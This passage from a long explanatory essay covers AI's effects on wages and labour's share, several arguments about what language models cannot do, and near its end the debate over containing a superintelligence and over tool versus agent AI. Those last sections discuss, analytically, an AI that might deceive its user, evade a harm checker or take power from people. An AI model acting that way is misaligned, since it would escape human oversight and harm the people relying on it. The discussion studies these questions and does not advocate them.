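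The gap widens with time. If AI counts only as capital, the country needs eight times as much capital to double its output, so each new investment adds less than the last. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a similar formula but includes digital workers in L, so firms can buy more of both inputs. Doubling both doubles output, which can fund the next doubling.

If software can do the work, how fast the economy grows depends mainly on the cost of an AI system that can flexibly replace a worker. Suppose that digital workers already far outnumber people, that each one produces $50,000 a year together with its equipment, and that the country invests 20% of its output. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows by 10% a year if a digital worker and its equipment cost $100,000, and doubles every year if they cost $10,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a forecaster needs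 to know the cost, which can't be learned by classifying AI as "labour" or "capital".

### Byrnes's complaint about economics courses

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2025 that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI. He meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as a combination of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills.

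Byrnes's first objection was that the words "labour" and "capital" mix up a superficial difference, whether something is human, with many unspoken assumptions that AGI would break. Students who learn that AGI is capital may picture something like an injection-moulding machine and no longer ask what AGI will try to do and who could stop it, questions that people who have only seen films about robots still ask.

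He also complained that students learn to expect markets to settle at a stable price. He objected to their treating growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a measure of how much the world is changing, because a cheap invention can change daily life without adding much to GDP. He also thought they hear more about trades that benefit both sides than about cases where the stronger side gains more by taking what it wants than by trading.

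Byrnes's *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, published in January, draws opposite predictions about prices from two economic patterns. Experience with labour suggests that when a population grows, the newcomers eventually find productive things to do, so work keeps its value. If AGI follows this pattern, the chips and robots that run it should stay expensive. But growing demand for manufactured goods tends to lower their price, because factories expand and learn to produce more cheaply. If AGI behaves like a product in this way, the chips and robots should become cheap, and people competing with them might not earn enough to eat.

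Byrnes concluded that the price depends on whether the supply of AGI grows faster than demand for it. High prices encourage firms to build more AGI, and low prices encourage them to find new uses for it. If firms can keep doing both, he expects the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year. This conflicts with a third lesson from economic history, that economies don't grow that fast.

An economist could answer that a market can have a price every day even if supply and demand keep growing. One of Byrnes's readers also asked what "high" and "low" were relative to. A chip might earn a lot compared with what it cost to make and still be a tiny part of a huge economy. These replies weaken the claim that the two lessons contradict each other, but they don't settle whether supply or demand will grow faster, and neither does deciding whether AGI is really labour.

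Byrnes's own definition can also mislead. His "AGI" must, by definition, be able to do everything an ambitious adult does, so it can compete with ambitious adults. People have to check whether a particular AI system meets that condition.

### Dividing inputs by what they do

Jakub Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, proposes two different categories, hardware and software. Hardware is whatever performs physical actions, and software is whatever processes the information needed to direct them. A weaver's arms and a loom are both hardware, while the weaver's planning and a computer program are both software.

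Grouping human thinking with AI, as this division does, draws attention to the fact that firms can keep adding computers but cannot give each person more brains. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that this limit on human thinking has held growth back. If computers could do all the essential thinking, output could eventually grow about as fast as computing power, which they put at 20 to 30% a year based on past trends. They assume that energy supplies and other equipment keep up.

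Accumulating machines could sustain growth without better technology even if computers were imperfect replacements for people. Growiec and Prettner explain that this requires a high enough elasticity of substitution, with a threshold somewhere above 1. The elasticity measures how readily firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. In the formula above it is exactly 1, so sustained growth requires better technology.

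Growiec's categories are more useful here because they group inputs by what they do. But someone could misuse them in the same way, by arguing that a program must be able to replace an accountant because both count as software. Finding out how well one replaces the other still takes evidence.

### What economists already had

Economists have some good replies to Byrnes. They have long used "human capital" to mean skills that people acquire by investing in education, so they know that labour and capital can overlap. Tyler Cowen, one of the economists Byrnes criticised, has written that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity. But the comparison with human capital is limited, because a company can copy a trained model onto every suitable computer it owns, which it can't do with a surgeon's skill.

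A stronger reply is that many growth models already let machines replace workers. They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. In the early versions, economists fixed in advance which tasks machines could do. An influential paper from 2003 limited machines to routine tasks, whose rules people can spell out. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind describes how that limit broke down as machines took over tasks that people perform without being able to explain how. Newer models let machines take on more tasks as they become cheaper or more capable.

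In such models, the same machines can raise wages at one stage and lower them at another. In *AGI Scenarios*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find a threshold in the share of tasks that machines can do. Below it, workers are scarce compared with machines and their wages stay high. Above it, an extra machine can substitute perfectly for an extra worker, and wages fall even though some tasks still need people. "Capital makes workers more productive" is therefore true in this model only below the threshold.

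In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that computers can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. He calls other work supplementary, which may include crafts and hospitality. Under these assumptions, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

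In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, computers and people multiplied each other's output. Afterwards they add to it separately.

When software can do the work, wages depend on what it would cost to replace people. If an hour of a therapist's work would take 50 units of computing, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere, the therapist earns $100 an hour. That pay stays the same while the economy grows. If H is the computing needed to replace all human work and Q is the computing available, workers' share of income is H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows.

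Computers could take decades to match the combined computing power of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. Even at the lower estimate for a brain, eight billion people have about 80,000 times as much computing power as the computers. If the computers' power grew by 30% a year, they would catch up in 43 years, and people's share of income would then be one half. This could happen much sooner, because the estimate for computers is from 2023, companies have been expanding AI computing power by more than 30% a year, and a program may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

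Restrepo's model shows that economists can use their existing methods to describe AI that replaces labour. Byrnes could still reply that many economists do not use such models when they comment on AI, and he said that he was not criticising all of them. The model also does not address his last complaint, because Restrepo assumes that people and the owners of computers trade peacefully.

### What comparative advantage proves

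Some people think David Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage guarantees that people will keep well-paid jobs. In 1817, Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each should concentrate on what it gives up least to produce, which is its comparative advantage. Susskind gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. Even if Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he shouldn't take up knitting, because every hour of it would take an hour away from football.

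The writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied this to AI. He imagined that a certain amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. If the AI sees the patient, the world gains $1,000 of medicine but loses $2,000 of engineering. It is better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, which produces $2,200 in total.

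This is correct but incomplete. Ricardo's theorem shows that people can be worse than an AI system at every task and still have useful work to do.

But the theorem does not determine what the doctor earns. Suppose manufacturers build so many chips that the computing the AI needs to see the patient now costs $20. If one AI appointment is worth five human ones, nobody has reason to pay the human doctor more than $4 for one. The doctor may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but can't earn a living from it. Susskind also distinguishes between having tasks to do and earning enough from them, and *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage is compatible with both mass displacement and a collapse in wages.

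Restrepo also explains why complete specialisation would not last. If computers did some essential tasks and left others entirely to people, the fixed amount of human work would limit output. Owners would do better to use some of their computers for the human tasks too. Ricardo's theory allows for this, because a very large country that trades with a small one may make both goods and set their relative price.

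### Whether computing power stays scarce

When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had said only that such jobs were possible, provided something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power could be such a limit, because people don't need it to work.

He argued that this would work with any finite amount of computing power, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. Using AI as a doctor therefore means giving up something ever more valuable.

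Restrepo's basic model is a counterexample. Computing power is finite at every moment and the economy grows without limit, yet the value of a unit of computing settles at a fixed level, and so do wages. Smith may still be right that pay will rise. In a second version of the model, where AI also does research and technology keeps improving, wages rise with technology, though more slowly than output. But that rise depends on the assumption about research, and comparative advantage alone would not produce it.

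Smith worries more about resources that AI and people both need. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, and their food became cheaper. But they also needed expensive city land for stables and people to look after them, and their owners found better uses for the land and the labour. Smith thinks AI could compete with people for energy in a similar way. If AI became valuable enough, its owners might bid up the price of energy until others could not afford food. He therefore favours some limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

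He also doubted that energy would be the only constraint on AI, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Rising factory costs are weak evidence that computing will stay scarce, because the computing those factories produce has become much cheaper, and wages depend on the price of computing.

Restrepo gives workers a better guarantee than comparative advantage does, by proving that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and earn more. The proof covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal, especially if a sudden advance lets computers take over the last task that only those workers could do. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The proof fails if the zone has to compete with data centres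 for land and energy, because the zone could be outbid for them, as happened with the horses' stables.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledges that two centuries of automation raised average wages without causing lasting mass unemployment. This history gives optimists some support, but in that time nobody could manufacture a replacement for a whole worker, so it contains no precedent for AI that can do every job.

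### Labour's share of income

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects to forecasts that labour's share will fall almost to zero. He argues that this needs special conditions, including that capital can substitute perfectly for labour. Restrepo's model assumes this within each task, since enough computing can always replace an hour of human work. Restrepo defends the assumption by imagining an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and matches the best human therapists, and asking who would still insist on a person.

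Some people might still pay for a human to do work that software can do. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but Susskind notes that human chess has become more popular, because spectators care who is playing. If people always spent a tenth of their income on things they wanted a human to do, and most of that money went to the humans, labour's share of income could not fall much below a tenth, however cheap computing became. The forecast that labour's share will fall to zero therefore depends partly on what customers will want, which cannot be worked out from a definition of capital.

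Labour's share of income in US businesses outside farming has already fallen, from roughly 63% in 2000 to 57% in the early 2010s and 54% in late 2025, according to official figures. If AI is counted as capital in the formula at the start, the share should not have changed. But most of the fall came before language models could do anyone's job, and economists have other explanations for it, including cheaper imports and the growing market power of large companies.

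The recent figures for labour's share of income are hard to interpret too. Statisticians have to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work and how much is a return on equipment. A chip maker's profits count as capital income, so a boom in building data centres can lower labour's share before the AI inside them replaces anyone. The share can also fall while pay rises, as it does in Restrepo's model, if other incomes rise faster. If pay for the tasks AI had learned to do fell towards the cost of the computing that does them, that would be better evidence that AI was replacing labour.

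## Arguments from what language models are to what they cannot do

Restrepo's forecast for wages assumes that computers with enough power can do any job. But some researchers have argued that language models will never do certain things, however large they get. A language model is a program trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes an answer by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and repeating.

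Some arguments deduce a limit on what language models can do from how they work, for example from the fact that they learn only from text. Engineers have since built much more capable models, so we can check several of these deductions against what those models can do.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. By form they meant what people can observe of language, such as sounds or marks on a page. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people use expressions to convey:

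M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. M contains pairs such as "Open the window!" and the wish that somebody open it. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. They defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. The argument then runs:

- Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
- A language model's training data contains only expressions.
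- Nobody can learn such a link from data that shows only one end of it.
- So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

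The octopus manages small talk with A well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks B how building it went. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks, but the octopus cannot help.

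*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that systems that deal only with forms cannot understand under Bender and Koller's definition. Read that way, the conclusion is true by definition, but it doesn't tell us how well a system can answer questions. Bender and Koller also made predictions about performance. They expected the messages of the octopus in their thought experiment to diverge eventually from those of someone who knew what the words referred to, and thought any system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test.

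### Bears and sums

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In one of its five answers, a survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Another says A should put the sticks over her head to avoid feeling fear. Bender and Koller judged that none of the five would help her.

They also prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

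This prediction failed almost at once. In May 2020, two months before Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3. Like GPT-2, it had learned only by predicting text, but it had over 200 times as many parameters as the version Bender and Koller had tested. GPT-3 got 77% of two-digit additions right without examples, and all of them when the prompt included some worked sums.

Bender and Koller had suggested that a system without meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of questions and answers. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit sums right, and OpenAI checked whether it had memorised them by searching its training data for 2,000 addition problems from the test. The search found only 17. GPT-3 had therefore learned something more general than a list of sums, but not the whole method, since it got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right.

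They had treated arithmetic as something outside language that a model would need to connect with. But number words in texts also follow the rules of addition, so a system can learn much of arithmetic from text alone. Whether it does depends on how much of the pattern the texts contain and how well training finds it, and neither can be deduced from the definition of meaning.

Programming raised a similar problem for the argument. Bender and Koller said that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to run them, because the text of a program does not include what it does. Colleagues objected that programmers often store tests alongside their code, which specify the output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller accepted this but thought that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests. But learning what the tests mean would already help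 a model predict text, because working out what a program would return makes it easier to predict the number at the end of a test.

Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but this is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than GPT-3's sums are, because companies now also train chatbots on pictures, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller had said that a system might learn some meaning from such data. By their definition, a system trained this way is no longer a language model, although people still call it one. Someone who argues that current chatbots cannot learn meaning because they are language models, and language models cannot learn meaning, is using "language model" in two senses.

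One of their predictions does hold for a model trained purely on text. If it has never received any information linking words to pictures, it cannot point out the coconut in a photograph. How much of that information it would need is an open question.

### Whether meaning requires a link to the world

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that Bender and Koller had assumed, without showing it, that reference to things in the world is the key to meaning. People understand "justice" although there is no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" although there cannot be one. They also understand "postage stamp" without knowing every possible stamp. If a country issued stamps made of glass or stamps that exist only online, people would still recognise them by their function, which is to pay the post office to deliver a letter.

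On this view, a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, or how its concept relates to other concepts. The concept of a postage stamp, for example, is related to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers proposed this long before language models existed. A model can learn many of these relations from text, because the people who wrote the text were using them. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out the law of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained on text had learned much of how colours relate to one another without having seen any. In another, a few examples were enough to connect a model's concepts with real ones.

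These findings are evidence against the premise that nobody can learn how two things are linked from data that shows only one of them. The octopus still can't tell which object is a coconut, but it may know so much about how coconuts relate to ropes, trees and food that it would need very little help to identify one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues something similar, citing evidence that models trained on different kinds of data arrange concepts in similar ways.

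Others defend language models by arguing that the models' words may refer to things in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such argument, by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to the galaxy in the same way.

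The dispute about meaning continues, and better performance may not end it. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers in language technology split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It is easier for a model to have meaning under Piantadosi and Hill's definition than under Bender and Koller's. But Piantadosi and Hill add that nobody can tell what a system means from its training data or design alone, and that researchers can find out only by examining how its internal states relate to one another.

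### A small chance of error at every word

Yann LeCun, who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, based his argument on how language models write. They are autoregressive, which means that they choose each token in the light of those before it. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

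P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about one chance in 23,000. On a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He accepted that training could reduce e, but not to zero.

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
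| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

According to *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this means that even halving the error rate, which would be an outstanding achievement, only doubles the length of text a model can write coherently.

There was evidence of a problem behind the formula. A model learns from text written by people, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and it may have seen few examples of how to continue after such mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this in older models and found that the extra errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. When the model always chose the most likely token, it made over 70% more errors.

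LeCun's calculation is correct, so any fault must lie in its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the chance of error is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun stated the independence assumption on his slide, and in a 2024 interview he called it a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

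### What happens if a model can correct itself

The third assumption is the weakest. In a comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the writer Gwern pointed out that models that write out their reasoning sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance that the answer is wrong can therefore fall as the model writes more, whereas in LeCun's formula it can only rise.

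Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning from the second to the first. If r is the chance that an answer that has gone off track gets back on at the next token, the chance that it is on track after n tokens is

P(on track) = (r + e(1 − e − r)^n) / (e + r)

Suppose e = 0.01, as before, and, for illustration, r = 0.1. After 1,000 tokens, the chance of being on track is about 91%, and it stays near that level however long the answer gets. If r is zero, the formula reduces to LeCun's.

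LeCun's formula gives the probability that every token is correct. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of writing 1,000 tokens without an error is about 0.00004. But people usually want to know whether the final answer is correct, and the two probabilities are the same only if the writer can't undo mistakes. A mathematician who tries an approach, sees that it fails and crosses it out can still finish with a valid proof.

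Some recent work still makes that assumption. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives limits on long outputs from the premise that adding tokens never brings a wrong text closer to the right one. The paper suggests that for code, the distance between two texts could be the number of failed tests. Yet if a Python program defines a function wrongly and then defines it again correctly further down, the second definition replaces the first. The program then passes tests it would have failed without the extra lines.

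The other assumptions are doubtful too. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only some tokens matter much, such as those that state facts or logical steps, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant parts of the text. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are always right, the answer is correct about 40% of the time.

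If the share of important tokens stays at 9%, the chance that all of them are right still falls exponentially as the answer gets longer, though more slowly. An answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 important ones, and the chance that all are right is about 0.01%. To avoid exponential decline, Arbuzov and colleagues need the number of important tokens to grow more slowly than the text or to stop growing. They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on the same benchmark.

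*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) applies the theory of imitation learning to this question. If a task has a single reward for a correct final answer, the imitator's performance does not depend explicitly on the length of the answer. It depends on how closely the imitator matches the expert over whole sequences. That match may get worse as sequences get longer, but how much worse has to be measured and can't be deduced from the fact that the system writes one token at a time.

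### Long tasks and checked proofs

The research organisation METR timed skilled people on software tasks and tested models on the same tasks. In 2025, it reported the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. This length was about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for the best model tested, and had doubled about every seven months. By late 2026, models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

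These results may still support part of LeCun's argument. The philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's data roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of the task, which gives the same exponential shape. At that constant risk, a model that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 80% of 19-minute ones. A model can correct many small mistakes in an hour of work and still have some chance of making one that it never detects.

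But an exponential decline sets a fixed limit only if the error rate is fixed. If the error rate halves every seven months, the length of task a model can manage doubles every seven months, and ten doublings multiply it by about 1,000. Engineers could double the length repeatedly, so "merely" doubling it added up to a large gain.

Computer-checked proofs are a stricter test because a program such as Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid. By late 2026, AI systems had written long proofs that passed. A model would need an error rate of about 7 per million tokens to have an even chance of writing 100,000 tokens without a mistake in one attempt. The systems can succeed with a higher error rate because they can submit a draft, read the error message and repair the faulty step. Their success is therefore better evidence that models can recover from errors than that they rarely make them.

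LeCun could answer that a model working with a proof checker is the kind of redesign he asked for. That would support his conclusion about a model that writes without feedback, but not the prediction that systems that write token by token are doomed, because a model working with a proof checker still writes token by token.

A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* defended a more careful version of LeCun's argument. He argued that a model should do worst on texts whose writers did their thinking in private, because its training data contains few examples of recovering from mistakes in such texts. He expected scientific papers to be much harder for models than forum posts. According to the post, solving the problem would take an enormous collection of models' mistakes corrected by people, which was unlikely ever to exist.

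Developers provided the practice another way, by giving models problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarding them for correct results. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way had begun to go back over its own steps, though nobody had written corrections for it to copy. The commenter was right that models needed experience of recovering from errors, but wrong to assume that it had to come from text written by people.

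Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun still saw language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He now stresses that AI should learn from video, sound and scientific data as well as text. That argument does not depend on the formula's assumptions, so their failure does not refute it.

### Averaging over every possible problem

Other arguments against machine intelligence use theorems about all possible problems. The best known are the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Roughly, they show that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

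In a small example, three switches control a lamp in some unknown way, and a learner has to predict whether the lamp will be on. The learner has seen what happens in five of the eight possible settings. The lamp could be on or off in each of the other three, which makes eight possible patterns. If all eight patterns are equally likely, every prediction method gets an average of 1.5 of the three unseen settings right, the same as tossing a coin.

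An electrician would do much better, because people don't wire lamps at random. If the lamp has followed the first switch in all five settings, it will probably follow it in the other three.

In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist because, by the no free lunch theorem, no method can beat chance across all possible problems. He wanted to show that an AI system could not rapidly improve itself to a level far above people. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the real world is much more orderly than a random one, so a mind can be good at a very wide range of real problems. The theorem also applies to human brains, so if it ruled out a machine that could learn physics, law and cooking, it would also rule out people who learn all three.

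Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method's built-in preferences can suit a particular kind of problem. For example, the networks that first did well at recognising photographs were designed around features of photographs. Nobody has proved mathematically that no suitable preferences exist for learning to do what people can do.

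### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that engineers cannot feasibly build human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of situations and of how people might behave in them. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The resulting program only has to do slightly better than random choice at picking a behaviour that people might display.

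They argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no computer could keep up. Their proof uses another problem that computer scientists had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives examples of inputs and outputs, with a promise that either a small, fast program predicts the outputs perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance, and must say which is true.

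Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could apply it to these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true; otherwise the second would be. This would quickly solve an intractable problem, so Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like only until somebody tests it rigorously.

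Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof. The examples in the second problem can come from almost any source, but Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour. A method might work well on human behaviour but fail on arbitrary examples. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every source, which computer scientists already knew.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that programs can learn. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, yet programs learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even show that no program could feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

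Many problems are intractable in general but easy in particular cases. One example is deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together. No known method is fast for every set, but a computer can answer quickly if each condition mentions at most two facts. Showing that a particular set is hard therefore requires looking at its conditions. Similarly, a proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of it, which van Rooij and colleagues do not give.

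They could reply that some human behaviour is unlearnable, since people can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper. Guerzhoy gives the example of someone who encrypts messages with a secret key. No program could learn to predict the result without the key, but neither could another person, so this limit does not separate machines from people. He does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible.

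Even a sound proof about human-like programs would not show what programs are incapable of doing. Ingenia's program succeeds when it does what a person might do, so a chess program that wins with moves no person would consider fails. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if the same theorem covered both, but a program doesn't need to make human mistakes to do a company's accounts.

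The way they treat apparent successes also makes the claim hard to test. They write that anyone who thinks an AI system is very human-like is not testing it critically enough. Careful tests often do reveal differences, which is useful to know. But if they take every success only as evidence that the test was too easy, they are protecting the conclusion as the philosophy student did when he decided that Socrates was not a man.

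### Checking every program for harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses a theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee to contain a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any person.

The proof that no perfect harm checker can exist relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A perfect harm checker would determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. Given any program T that is harmless in itself, one could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

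The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is sound, but its conclusion about containment depends on an unusual definition. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. In the ordinary sense, a locked cell contains a prisoner even if it also stops him from doing harmless things, and a computer that nobody switches on is contained too. The theorem rules out a perfect sorting of programs into harmful and harmless, but it does not rule out every way of preventing harm.

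For example, a cautious checker could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless and refuse to run it if it found none. This checker always gives an answer, and if its description of harm is right and its proofs are valid, it never approves a harmful program. It will reject some harmless programs, and Turing's result implies that any improved version would still reject some. The theorem does not establish whether the checker would approve anything useful in practice.

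Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people safely run billions of programs without a general harm checker, and that engineers prove facts about particular kinds of program, including some that schedule trains. But they think this cannot help with superintelligence, because it would use a fully general programming language and take in the state of the whole world.

The choice of language is not a decisive obstacle. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core written in the general-purpose language C, behaves as its specification requires. The second reason is much stronger. Nobody has a precise description of harm to people, or of how the world would respond to everything a superintelligence might do. Those are good grounds for worry, but they do not depend on Turing's theorem.

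The same paper's comparison with busy beavers shows that particular cases of a problem can be solvable even when the general problem is not. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No method can identify busy beavers for every number of states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the question was open even for five states, partly because nobody had proved whether about 40 machines would run forever. In 2024, an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled the behaviour of every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. They also found a six-state machine whose behaviour depends on a question much like the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Turing's theorem applies to the general problem, but nobody could have predicted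 from it that people would succeed with five states or have such difficulty with six.

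## Whether an AI system is a tool or an agent

People would need to contain a superintelligence only if it might do something they did not want. Many doubt that it could, because they think of AI as a tool. A calculator does nothing until somebody uses it, so if AI is a tool too, the only danger is that people will use it badly. Others call AI an agent, meaning something that chooses its actions and acts to bring about an outcome, and conclude that it might take power from people.

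The best-known dispute about these labels began in 2011, before anyone had built an AI system general enough to test either side's claims. Such systems now exist, so we can separate the claims that were true by definition from the predictions, and check the predictions.

### A Google Maps for every question

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on making future AI safe. He discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the institute's work important. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of their conversation and emails, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could work out the consequences of different actions could not simply report them. He pictured a two-line program in which one line would predict the result of a given action and the other would print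 the prediction.

Tallinn thanked Karnofsky for a scenario he hadn't considered, but objected that somebody could connect the program in it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and then carried that action out. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they manage to hook the car up to it, and he called doing that "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

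Karnofsky developed the idea the following year in a long critique of the institute, part of which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another. It has no reason to trick the user, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. Karnofsky distinguished two sets of instructions with the same first step:

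- A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity P, given the data it has. It then shows the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives.
- An agent calculates which action would maximise P, given the data it has. It then carries out the action.

A tool AI, in Karnofsky's sense, looks for the action that would make some quantity as high as possible but does nothing to raise that quantity in the world. He concluded that it would be a category error to say that such a program wants something, and that there was no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

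Most of that conclusion comes from the definition. A program that only calculates from fixed data and then reports its results openly does not manipulate anyone. But open reporting is part of the definition of tool AI, so people have to check that a system reports openly before they can call it a tool in this sense.

Karnofsky's other claims were predictions. He thought tool AI should be the "default picture" of AGI, because practically all software could run as a tool. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system would score its possible actions in a separate step before taking one. If so, programmers could always leave out the instruction to act.

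Karnofsky also found the other side arguing from a definition. People had often referred him to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro for the claim that AGI would probably have certain goals. Omohundro explained at the start that calling a system an artificial intelligence means that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". By that definition, Karnofsky's two-line program is not an AI. The paper's conclusions may hold for every AI in Omohundro's sense, but they don't establish whether engineers will build one.

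### Choosing a plan and explaining it

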